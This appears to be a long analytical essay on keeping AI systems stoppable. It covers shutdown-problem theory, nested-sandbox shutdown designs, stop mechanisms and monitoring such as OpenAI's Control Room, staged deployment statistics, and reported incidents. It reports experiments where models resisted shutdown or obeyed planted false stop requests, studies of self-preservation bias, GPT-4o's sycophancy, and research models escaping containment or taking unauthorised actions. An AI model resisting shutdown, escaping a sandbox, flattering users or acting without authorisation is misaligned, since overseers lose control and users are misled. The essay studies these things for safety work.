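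One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of its actions, not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a shutdown, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects after one. Making shutdown more attractive can therefore turn an agent that resists shutdown into one that seeks it.

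Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, and still drop it when its owner tells it to. The agent also learns from a request that somebody expects harm if it continues. This is a fair limit on what the theorem proves, but the reply works only if the agent cares about people's wishes and trusts the request. If it distrusts the request, Neth's objection applies again. Thorstad thinks anyone predicting catastrophe has to argue for more than imperfect obedience, and should explain why an agent would ignore an emphatic warning that its actions would be disastrous.

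Thornley proposes solving this by building agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time. They can still prefer one outcome to another if both take equally long. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in simple grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could extend the game. The agents learned to choose at random among the possible game lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as possible within each.

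Thorstad objects that this can waste much of an agent's ability. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would always pick the long game and collect 100. The loss arises only when the agent's choices affect how long it runs, so it could be serious for an agent managing its own servers but close to zero for a chatbot whose session ends when the customer leaves.

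### Giving a system the goal of shutting down

A more unusual idea is to make shutdown the system's main goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defended a version of this in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, and Conitzer (2026) develops it in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* to protect against systems that turn out more capable than their developers expected.

Conitzer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a button outside it shuts the AI down. The AI's first goal is to press the button, and its second is to do useful work. It does the work while it can't get out of the inner sandbox, and if it becomes capable enough to get out, it presses the button and stops. For example, developers who don't want the AI to gain free access to the internet could set up a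 public website that triggers shutdown on the first visit.

Soares and colleagues objected that a system whose goal is to be shut down might manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it sounds. Conitzer proposes ensuring that any ability to manipulate people also gives the AI an easier way to reach the shutdown button.

Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerously capable AI if four things held:

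- Any AI with a dangerous ability can also get out of the inner sandbox, and so can some weaker AIs.
- Developers test one of these weaker AIs before they try a dangerous one.
- That AI immediately gets out and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

These conditions are demanding, as Conitzer says. The first requires someone to anticipate every dangerous ability, so the proposal is least reliable against unforeseen failures, which are where an emergency stop is most valuable. The last would be hard for a company to meet after its product had switched itself off, because strengthening the inner sandbox would get the product working again.

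Conitzer also warns that people might depend on such an AI for years before it found a way to shut itself down. They would then lose its work without notice, and if a newly published discovery was the cause, older versions might shut down too. A hospital using this AI would need a fallback at least as much as a hospital whose supplier could withdraw the model.

### Conflicting instructions or self-preservation

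Researchers have begun to test whether language models stop when told to. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction giving shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

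Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in only 7% of runs at first and in 84% after they told it to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and it did so again when they said a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clearer instructions, across 500 runs.

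Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that conflicting instructions explain the earlier results better than a survival drive does. The user had asked for answers to the problems, and shutdown prevented the model from giving them. All three models always complied when the request to stop came after the work was finished. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle.

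Some readers of the post disagreed. One argued that the instrumental argument predicts that a model will resist shutdown in order to finish a task, and that a stronger instruction outweighs this incentive without removing it. One of the researchers replied that such resistance is much easier to manage if developers can override it in plain words than if a model carries its own goal from one task to the next. Another reader pointed to Anthropic's experiments, in which most models acted against their own replacement even though it threatened no goal they had been given. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

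The results with clearer instructions are strong evidence that these models had no overriding drive to survive. They don't rule out a weaker tendency, and 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The cause matters less to an operator during an emergency, because a model that misunderstands an order to stop keeps running just like one pursuing its own goal. It matters more afterwards, because better wording may fix only the misunderstanding.

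### Tests on models from 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded programming sessions and noted how seven models responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six kinds of request and ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one collection, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on the third, which consisted of real developers' conversations.

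An earlier round of tests had no signature check. The researchers also planted false stop requests in files that the models read while working, and the right response to these requests was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the collection with the most failures.

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request, out of 32 |
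|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a way to verify stop requests, a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored a genuine request but stopped for most of the false ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but also many of the genuine ones. This is a practical case of Neth's problem of misleading signals. A signature makes a genuine request easier to trust, and Fable 5's failures on this collection disappeared when it could check one.

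Doubt about who sent the request to stop explains only some of the failures. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of the non-compliant replies called the request suspicious and 22% prioritised the task. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request. Some of these may be due to confusion, since 18.5% of the non-compliant replies there agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. A model's stated reason also may not be the cause of its behaviour.

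These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the tasks and the definition of failure differ. Biyani and colleagues tested only programming work and goals that came from the user. They also tested only how a model replied to a request it had already received, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

### Whether larger models resist more

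Nobody has shown that scale by itself makes a model more likely to resist shutdown. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, the three most capable models resisted most, which fits the idea that resistance requires planning. In the 2026 tests, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, had the highest failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2. Both experiments compared models from different companies, so differences in training could explain either result.

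*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) provides some comparisons within model families. The researchers asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same performance figures. The researchers counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system when answering as that system, but favoured replacing it when answering as the new one.

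Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters did this in 66% of cases, compared with 28.5% for Llama-3.3 with 70 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored 55% with 20 billion parameters and 51.5% with 120 billion, a difference within the variation between runs. More reasoning had a clearer effect, reducing the smaller gpt-oss model's score from 70% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. The researchers conclude that the bias isn't an inevitable consequence of scale, though they warn that longer reasoning may also help a model detect that it is being tested.

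The experiment measured recommendations, so it doesn't show whether a model would obey an order to stop. Some of the effect may come from models playing the role they were assigned. A low score isn't always a sign of good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at 3.5%, but in a separate test with real models it often agreed to be replaced by weaker models.

The number of deployed copies also matters. If a company told 10,000 running copies of a model to stop and 0.3% didn't, 30 would keep working. The company would then need a way to stop them that didn't depend on their following instructions.

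## The case that engineering can keep systems stoppable

If a few running copies of a model keep going after an order to stop, whoever controls the machines can still stop them, because a language model produces each piece of text through a calculation that the controller can refuse to run. Engineers who think AI systems can remain stoppable argue more broadly that a stop can work even if nobody predicted the failure or understands its cause. A boiler's relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure passes a limit, whether the cause is a broken thermostat, a blocked pipe or something that has never happened before. People only have to detect that something is wrong and have a safe state to bring the system to.

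If the engineers are right, people could still stop AI systems in time even if the systems' failures became steadily harder to foresee. Nobody can list every way a large model could fail, but building a reliable stop mechanism is a much smaller task, and other industries have done it for decades.

### How industry builds a stop

In a chemical plant, one set of instruments usually runs the process and a separate set guards it. Suppose a controller keeps a tank three-quarters full by opening and closing an inlet valve. The safety system has its own level sensor, its own simple logic and a second valve, which it closes if the tank becomes 90% full. A bug in the controller can't disable the safety system, because they share no software. The insurer could similarly add a small program that blocks any policy suspensions after the fifth each night until a manager approves them. If someone switched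 off the faulty model at midnight and the fraud check began flagging every claim, this program would stop the suspensions after the first five families, even if nobody had predicted the problem.

Engineers also design safeguards that leave the system in a safe state when they break. In a train's air brakes, pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and if the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction.

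Duplicate sensors protect against the failure of one, but they can cause more false alarms. Suppose sensors fail independently, and each misses 1% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. With two sensors, either of which can stop the plant, the chance of missing an emergency falls to 0.01%, but false alarms occur on about 2% of days. Many plants install three sensors and stop when any two agree, which makes both rates about 0.03%.

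A safety valve may have to move only once in several years, so it can be stuck for a long time before anyone finds out. Regular tests limit how long such a hidden fault can last. If hidden faults arise at a low, constant rate, then approximately:

chance of failure when needed = fault rate × time between tests / 2

A valve with a 2% chance of sticking in any year has a 1% chance of failing in an emergency if operators test it every year, and about a 5% chance if they test it every five years. Drills make staff more reliable too, because people who have rehearsed a shutdown are less likely to spend 20 minutes looking for someone with the authority to order one.

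### How often a stop would fail

If a company gives ten stop orders a year and each has a 1% chance of failing, it will have one failed stop per decade on average. If it adds a second, fully independent way of stopping the system that also fails 1% of the time, both will fail on only 0.01% of orders, or once in a thousand years on average.

Now suppose that a tenth of the faults that disable one stop also disable the other. Each stop has a 0.1% chance of failing through a shared fault and a 0.9% chance of failing through a fault of its own, so:

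chance that both fail = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%

At ten orders a year, that is one failed stop in about 90 years. The second stop still helps a great deal, but shared faults remove most of the benefit it would have if the two stops failed independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that an order fails | Average time between failed stops |
|---|---|---|
| One stop | 1% | 10 years |
| Two independent stops | 0.01% | 1,000 years |
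| Two stops, a tenth of faults shared | 0.108% | About 90 years |
| Three stops, a tenth of faults shared by all | 0.1% | About 100 years |
| Two stops, a twentieth of faults shared | 0.059% | About 170 years |

Adding a third stop with the same shared faults gains the company about ten years, while halving the shared faults gains it about 80 years, so the company should spend its money on making the two stops different. If one works through software and the other cuts the power, they should not depend on the same password, network or engineer.

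Shared causes are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change in July 2025 to computers that mainly managed low-priority work. The same computers also managed some public services, so ChatGPT's search function had many more errors for about 35 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. In another outage, a protective circuit breaker was part of the cause. According to OpenAI, the breaker had paused some changes to how the company's computers were shared among models, but automatic systems kept queuing more changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, the queued changes all took effect at once, and several of the programs that run the models went out of service together. Both outages were short and neither involved a failed attempt to stop a system, but the second is a small example of Perrow's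 and Leveson's warning that safeguards can introduce new ways to fail.

Engineers can also test a stop thoroughly enough for the reliability it needs, which is an advantage over the systems it guards. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test flight software for a failure rate of one in a billion. A stop that people use ten times a year doesn't need to be nearly that reliable. By the rule of three, 300 successful drills in a row give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stops fail, and 3,000 give the same confidence for 0.1%. A developer could run 300 drills on research jobs in a day. Drills on a service that hospitals use would be far more disruptive, and any drill can miss a fault that occurs only in a real emergency, such as an overloaded network.

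### OpenAI's stop system

OpenAI has applied several of these principles to its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, a delay OpenAI is working to eliminate.

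If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all requests that depend on it are refused until it works again. The stop also doesn't depend on researchers writing a stop function into their own programs, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. So Control Room is separate from the model it guards and fails safe, as a good industrial stop should.

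The system covers research workloads, including all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to the company's public services. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that those services have a more centralised technical set-up and that it already has ways to take models down and respond to emergencies. Anthropic's shutdown in June is better evidence that a developer can switch off a public model quickly.

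Refusing every request when the safeguard fails is also a much easier choice in research. If Control Room goes down, researchers lose some hours of work. If a public service followed the same rule, a fault in the stop system could cut off every hospital and insurer that used the model. Whether refusing requests is safer depends on what customers can do without the model.

### A failed stop and an eleven-day pause

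On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If a 35-second stop had followed the alert, the episode would have lasted less than 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

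In this case detection was fairly quick and executing the stop took most of the time, the reverse of the insurer's problem. The monitor worked as the engineers' reply requires, but the stop it was supposed to trigger did not. One failure isn't enough to estimate how often OpenAI's stops fail, but it suggests that nobody had recently tested the connection between the alert and the shutdown under the same conditions.

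OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of safeguards, 日本時事新聞 reports. During the pause, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but didn't meet OpenAI's standard for avoiding unauthorised actions. TechSpot reports that OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident and planned to train another from scratch.

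OpenAI also halted access to one of its models during a limited internal trial, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The model worked on long, open-ended tasks, including mathematical research, and had taken actions that users had not authorised. OpenAI did not need a complete list of the model's failure modes to stop it. The company then added tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored restricted use.

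Both cases are good evidence that a leading developer can interrupt valuable work when it detects a problem. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer can stop a model that thousands of firms rely on, because OpenAI's researchers could wait and customers were still using its older models.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case for a shutdown mechanism, a developer might claim that operators can halt any job within a minute, and support this with the results of drills, including some with the main network down. The developer should also list the assumptions behind the claim, such as that no copy of the model is running elsewhere. An outside engineer can then check each part of the case.

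OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before a company continues any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity. Engineers can still argue that systems can be kept stoppable, since showing that a model can be shut off requires proving far less than showing that everything it might do is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company also varies its safeguards between research, internal use and public release, and reviews a model's safety before each step.

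A company can also use such documents to justify carrying on. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report when it argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. That may have been correct, but a company that judges its own safety case has a strong interest in approving it, which is why aviation and nuclear power have independent regulators who can reject one.

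### When switching off is dangerous

The engineers' reply requires a safe state, and for some kinds of work, switching the system off isn't safe. A patient on a ventilator still has to breathe, and an electricity grid can collapse if supply doesn't match demand second by second.

Engineers answer that the safe state can be a simpler way of running. When an automated insulin pump loses the signal from its glucose sensor, it can return to a preset dose. On a power grid, devices called governors raise a station's output when the frequency of the current drops, without instructions from a central computer. If a learned system that plans the stations' output stops, the governors can keep supply and demand balanced while people take over. As a last resort, automatic switches disconnect some neighbourhoods to save the rest of the grid.

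The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version of this design in 2001. A complex controller runs the system as long as it performs well, and a simple, thoroughly checked one takes over before the system reaches a state the simple one can't handle. Engineers can use this design without understanding the complex controller, but they need to know the limits of the simple one.

Suppose a grid's simple controls can make up for a sudden shortage of 500 megawatts. If the learned system runs the grid so that losing the system would cause a shortage of at most 400 megawatts, people can safely stop it at any time. The operator could save money by letting it run the grid with smaller reserves, so that losing the system might cause a shortage of 700 megawatts. The grid would work just as well on an ordinary day, but nobody could safely switch the learned system off.

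Some designers choose to do without a simple fallback. Certain fighter jets are so unstable that no pilot could fly them without a computer, so they carry several flight computers in case one fails. Several copies of one learned model would be much less reassuring, because they would share the same weaknesses. The engineers' answer is convincing for hospitals and grids that keep a simple mode and stay within its limits. But they give up some of the performance they bought the learned system for, and competition gives them a reason to use up that safety margin.

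### Noticing a failure nobody expected

A shutdown mechanism doesn't help if no one detects the failure, and an unfamiliar failure may be hard to recognize. A boiler's safety valve works because nearly every dangerous fault raises the pressure. A hospital discharge letter that omits a drug, however, looks much like a complete one, so the error can go unnoticed.

Engineers reply that people can watch for the consequences of a failure even when they can't list its causes. A sudden rise in flags from the insurer's fraud check would suggest dropped lines, whatever the reason. The insurer could also check random claims against the originals. Its model handles 800 claims a day, 40 (5%) of them bilingual. If a clerk checks 20 random claims a day, the chance of finding at least one faulty claim is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, on the first day and 87% within two. But if the fault affected only one claim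 in 10,000, the same checks would take about 500 days on average to find one.

OpenAI describes a monitor that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a user's instructions or a safety limit. These signs can appear in many kinds of failure that nobody has listed. When the monitor finds one, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

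That last step matters because a monitor broad enough to catch unfamiliar failures will also raise many false alarms. Suppose one session in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also stops 0.1% of ordinary sessions. In a million sessions, it stops nine bad ones and about 1,000 good ones. If each false alarm delays a user by half a minute, the total delay is about eight hours, which is small compared with the damage the nine bad sessions could do. But if every alarm shut down a hospital's service, the hospital would soon disable the monitor.

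The monitor also needs the right evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has said that a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web. The outlet also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires 20% extra computing power. In July, OpenAI began treating its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident only after an internal service they were using had become unstable and stopped, according to 日本時事新聞. The company has since extended monitoring to all internal use of models with tools. The 15-minute alert in September suggests this helped, though one quick detection can't show how many problems the monitor has missed.

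When detection is slow, engineers can limit how much damage a system does in the meantime. The maximum loss before a stop is roughly:

loss = harm per second × seconds until the stop

The agent that deleted one file a second destroyed 1,240 files before anyone stopped it. If its permissions had allowed only one deletion a minute, it would have destroyed about 20. A speed limit like this works against failures nobody has thought of, and so does a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for a month. Neither helps much when a single action can do serious harm, such as publishing a patient's records.

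### Fallbacks that nobody uses

A fallback is expensive to keep and tends to stop working when nobody uses it. Clerks forget how to handle unusual claims, passwords expire, and the old software no longer accepts the new forms. If a fallback has a 20% chance of breaking in any year, the formula for hidden faults gives about a 10% chance that it will be broken when needed if the firm tests it annually, and less than 1% if the firm tests it monthly.

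Engineers would respond by using the fallback in ordinary work. US hospitals run their emergency generators every month. The insurer could permanently send 5% of its model's claims to clerks, or 40 a day, slightly less than one clerk's work at the old rate of 50. The clerks would stay in practice, and their results could be used to check the model's.

The fallback also doesn't have to replace everything the system does. If 10% of claims are urgent, such as those from people who have lost their homes, two clerks can handle these 80 claims a day while the other 720 wait. That may be an adequate safe state for an insurer for a few days, but the backlog would grow by 720 claims a day, so the arrangement suits a pause much better than a permanent withdrawal.

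Some organisations can't afford even this much. A workshop report on AI in critical infrastructure by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that resources differed widely between operators and that companies were often unclear about who was responsible for AI risk. One participant compared that responsibility to a "hot potato" passed around among executives. A firm with no responsible executive is unlikely to pay for a fallback or to know who can order a stop. The report recommends that operators share staff and knowledge in emergencies. This could help a small water company whose own system has failed, but it would help much less if a developer had switched off a model that every water company in the region uses.

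CSET also urges operators to be cautious about using newer AI for critical tasks and to assess first whether they are ready for it. For some operators, the easiest way to keep a system stoppable will be to avoid relying on it for work that can't be delayed.

### Whether organisations have time to prepare

All of this takes time, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to have it. They think adoption will lag well behind what AI can do, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, habits and regulations change slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They argue that people can keep AI under control with familiar methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits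 on access.

This view doesn't require failures to be foreseeable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom saw the incidents mainly as a crisis in getting models to pursue the right goals. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling AI transformative but still expected human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They treat model alignment as one defence among several.

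The evidence on how quickly organizations adopt AI is mixed. The Pentagon came to rely on Claude within about a year of the contract, despite its strict approval rules. Even slow adoption wouldn't settle whether systems stay stoppable, because it delays reliance without preventing it.

Slow adoption gives organisations time to build simple modes, test stops and train staff before a system becomes indispensable, but they have to choose to use it that way. Kapoor and his colleagues say that resilience, which includes a society's ability to keep working when AI fails, is the most neglected defence and must become central. If they are right about the neglect, organisations have made little use of that time so far.

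## What gradual deployment can and cannot show

Gradual deployment, the other main reply to the argument, is meant to give organisations a better chance to prepare by introducing a system slowly, so that its faults come to light along the way. An unforeseen failure should then appear while the old way of working still exists and stopping the system would cause little disruption. This works only if people learn about the system faster than they come to rely on it.

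### How a staged release works

In a gradual deployment, the developer gives the system to a small group, monitors the results, and widens the release only if the results meet criteria set in advance. Otherwise, the developer returns to the earlier version or the smaller group. The insurer, for example, could have given its model 10% of claims (about 2,400) for a month and had clerks check every one. It could have moved on to half the claims if no more than two had errors, and returned everything to the clerks if more than 20 did. About 120 of the claims would have been bilingual, so this trial would have exposed the dropped lines if the fault was already there.

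The insurer should set these limits before the trial starts, because afterwards managers who want the model will be tempted to accept whatever error rate it produced.

Stages can also differ in who gets access, as in OpenAI's progression from research to internal use to public release. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic likewise restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations before it reopened Fable 5 worldwide. But a government order had caused the interruption, so the sequence is little evidence of what monitoring had found. Expert users are more likely to notice a fault and cope with it, but they also use a system differently from later users.

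Regulators can also control the stages of deployment. In 2014 California set rules for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, and in 2018 it set rules for testing and operating them without one. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, proposed by San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA), would add explicit steps backwards, so that an operator could advance a stage, receive provisional status or return to the previous stage.

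OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it learns from real use because it "can't predict every issue", and that such use helps it spot subtle or emerging problems such as changes in tone. For the most serious risks it knows about, it relies on extensive testing before launch. So OpenAI gives real use a fairly limited role, which is to find moderately harmful problems that its tests missed.

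### What a clean record supports

If none of the n tasks in the first stage fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the rule of three. A next stage of 10n tasks could then produce about 30 failures. For example, an insurer that has processed 10,000 claims without a serious error could still see about 30 serious errors in the next 100,000.

Thirty is an upper bound, and the likely number is lower. But the record also looks weak by another calculation. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely before the trial, the chance of completing the next 10n tasks without a failure would be about 1 in 11. That assumption is too pessimistic for a system that engineers have already tested, so the conclusion depends heavily on what people had reason to believe before the trial.

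### Adding prior confidence

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how to combine that earlier belief with a record of safe operation. "Bootstrapping" here means using a little confidence to justify a little operation, which, if safe, justifies more of both.

Let P be the probability, judged before the trial, that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would get through the first stage without failing, and let the next stage be k times as large as the first. Then:

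confidence in a clean next stage = (P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

The numerator is the chance that both stages are clean, and the denominator is the chance that the first one is. Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues use whichever value gives the lowest confidence. That value corresponds to a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

For example, suppose the insurer was 93% sure that its system had no fault that could wrongly suspend a policy. It has now processed 10,000 claims without a wrongful suspension and plans to process 100,000 more. The worst case is a fault that strikes about once in 40,000 claims:

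1. A fault like this has a 78% chance of staying hidden for 10,000 claims, so the clean record lowers the probability of a fault only from 7% to about 5.5%.
2. If the fault exists, it has a 92% chance of appearing in the next 100,000 claims.
3. The chance of a wrongful suspension in the next stage is therefore about 5.5% × 92%, or 5%, and the insurer can be 95% confident of avoiding one.

If the insurer had been only 50% sure at the start, the same record would raise its confidence to about 60%. The table shows how much prior confidence a developer needs, according to Bishop and colleagues.

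| Next stage, compared with everything so far | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as large | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same size | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 10 times as large | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as large | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record justifies a good deal of confidence when the next step is small, but when the next step is 100 times as large, nearly all the confidence has to come from what people believed before the trial. Small steps don't make a fault less likely to exist. If the insurer starts out 82% sure that there is no fault, there is still an 18% chance that there is one, however many steps it takes. But small steps give it a better chance of finding the fault while the system is easy to stop.

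A clean record also covers less future time when deployment is growing. In one of the paper's examples, a clean record justifies confidence in five times as much driving as the cars have already done. With a fixed number of cars, one clean year would cover the next five years. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the same record covers only about another year and a half. A hosted AI model can gain users much faster than a factory can build cars, so its record could cover an even shorter period.

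The result holds only if the system, its use and the mix of tasks stay the same. A company can learn little about winter driving from summer driving, and an AI developer that updates its model must start a new record unless it can show that the update made nothing worse. A single failure also invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is a strong warning about a car that should have less than one per 100 million. They add that repairs to a learned system may raise and lower its failure rate without clearly improving it.

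The prior is the hardest part to justify. Bishop and colleagues find it plausible that a simple system in a controlled place, such as a driverless truck in a mine, has no dangerous fault. They don't expect this of cars that depend on machine learning and drive on public roads, so for those they suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is very low. This works for a short early period but then needs support from other evidence. A large language model is more like the car. Nobody could be 93% sure that it will never garble a claim, but someone might be that sure about a small program that blocks policy suspensions after the fifth each night. The method is therefore better suited to simple safeguards than to the models they restrict.

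Careful engineers also get their priors wrong. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong such assessments can be.

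Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the approach for self-driving cars. In his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argued that using incident-free miles to justify more miles exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of new software have the same problem. He would widen a release as the safety case gets stronger, not just because the cars have driven more miles. Bishop and colleagues also want evidence from before the trial, so they mostly disagree with Koopman about whether anyone can have enough of it for a car on a public road.

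A record can also mislead by leaving out detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. If its log combines false alarms and missed dangers into one error count, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

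### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

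OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. The results of its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

A larger trial would probably have given the same result. The fault affected ordinary conversations, so even a few thousand users must have seen plenty of it. But OpenAI judged the trial by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of answers that flatter them. It had also used such ratings to train the update, so the behaviour that training had encouraged also tended to score well in the trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy.

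The reversal is good evidence that a developer can undo an update for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. But it was an easy case, because the previous version was ready and did the same work. The update was also less than a week old, so almost nobody could have built anything that depended on it. Users protested much harder when OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself, which some of them had talked to for over a year.

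Afterwards, OpenAI planned to add a test phase with volunteers in some cases, and committed to blocking a launch if its testers object, even when the ratings are good. Both changes address the problem, which was what the company measured and how it weighed the results.

### The withdrawal of Cruise's driverless cars

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The car hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

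The car's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. Here, the maneuver injured her further. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. It would not have dragged her if it had waited for their approval.

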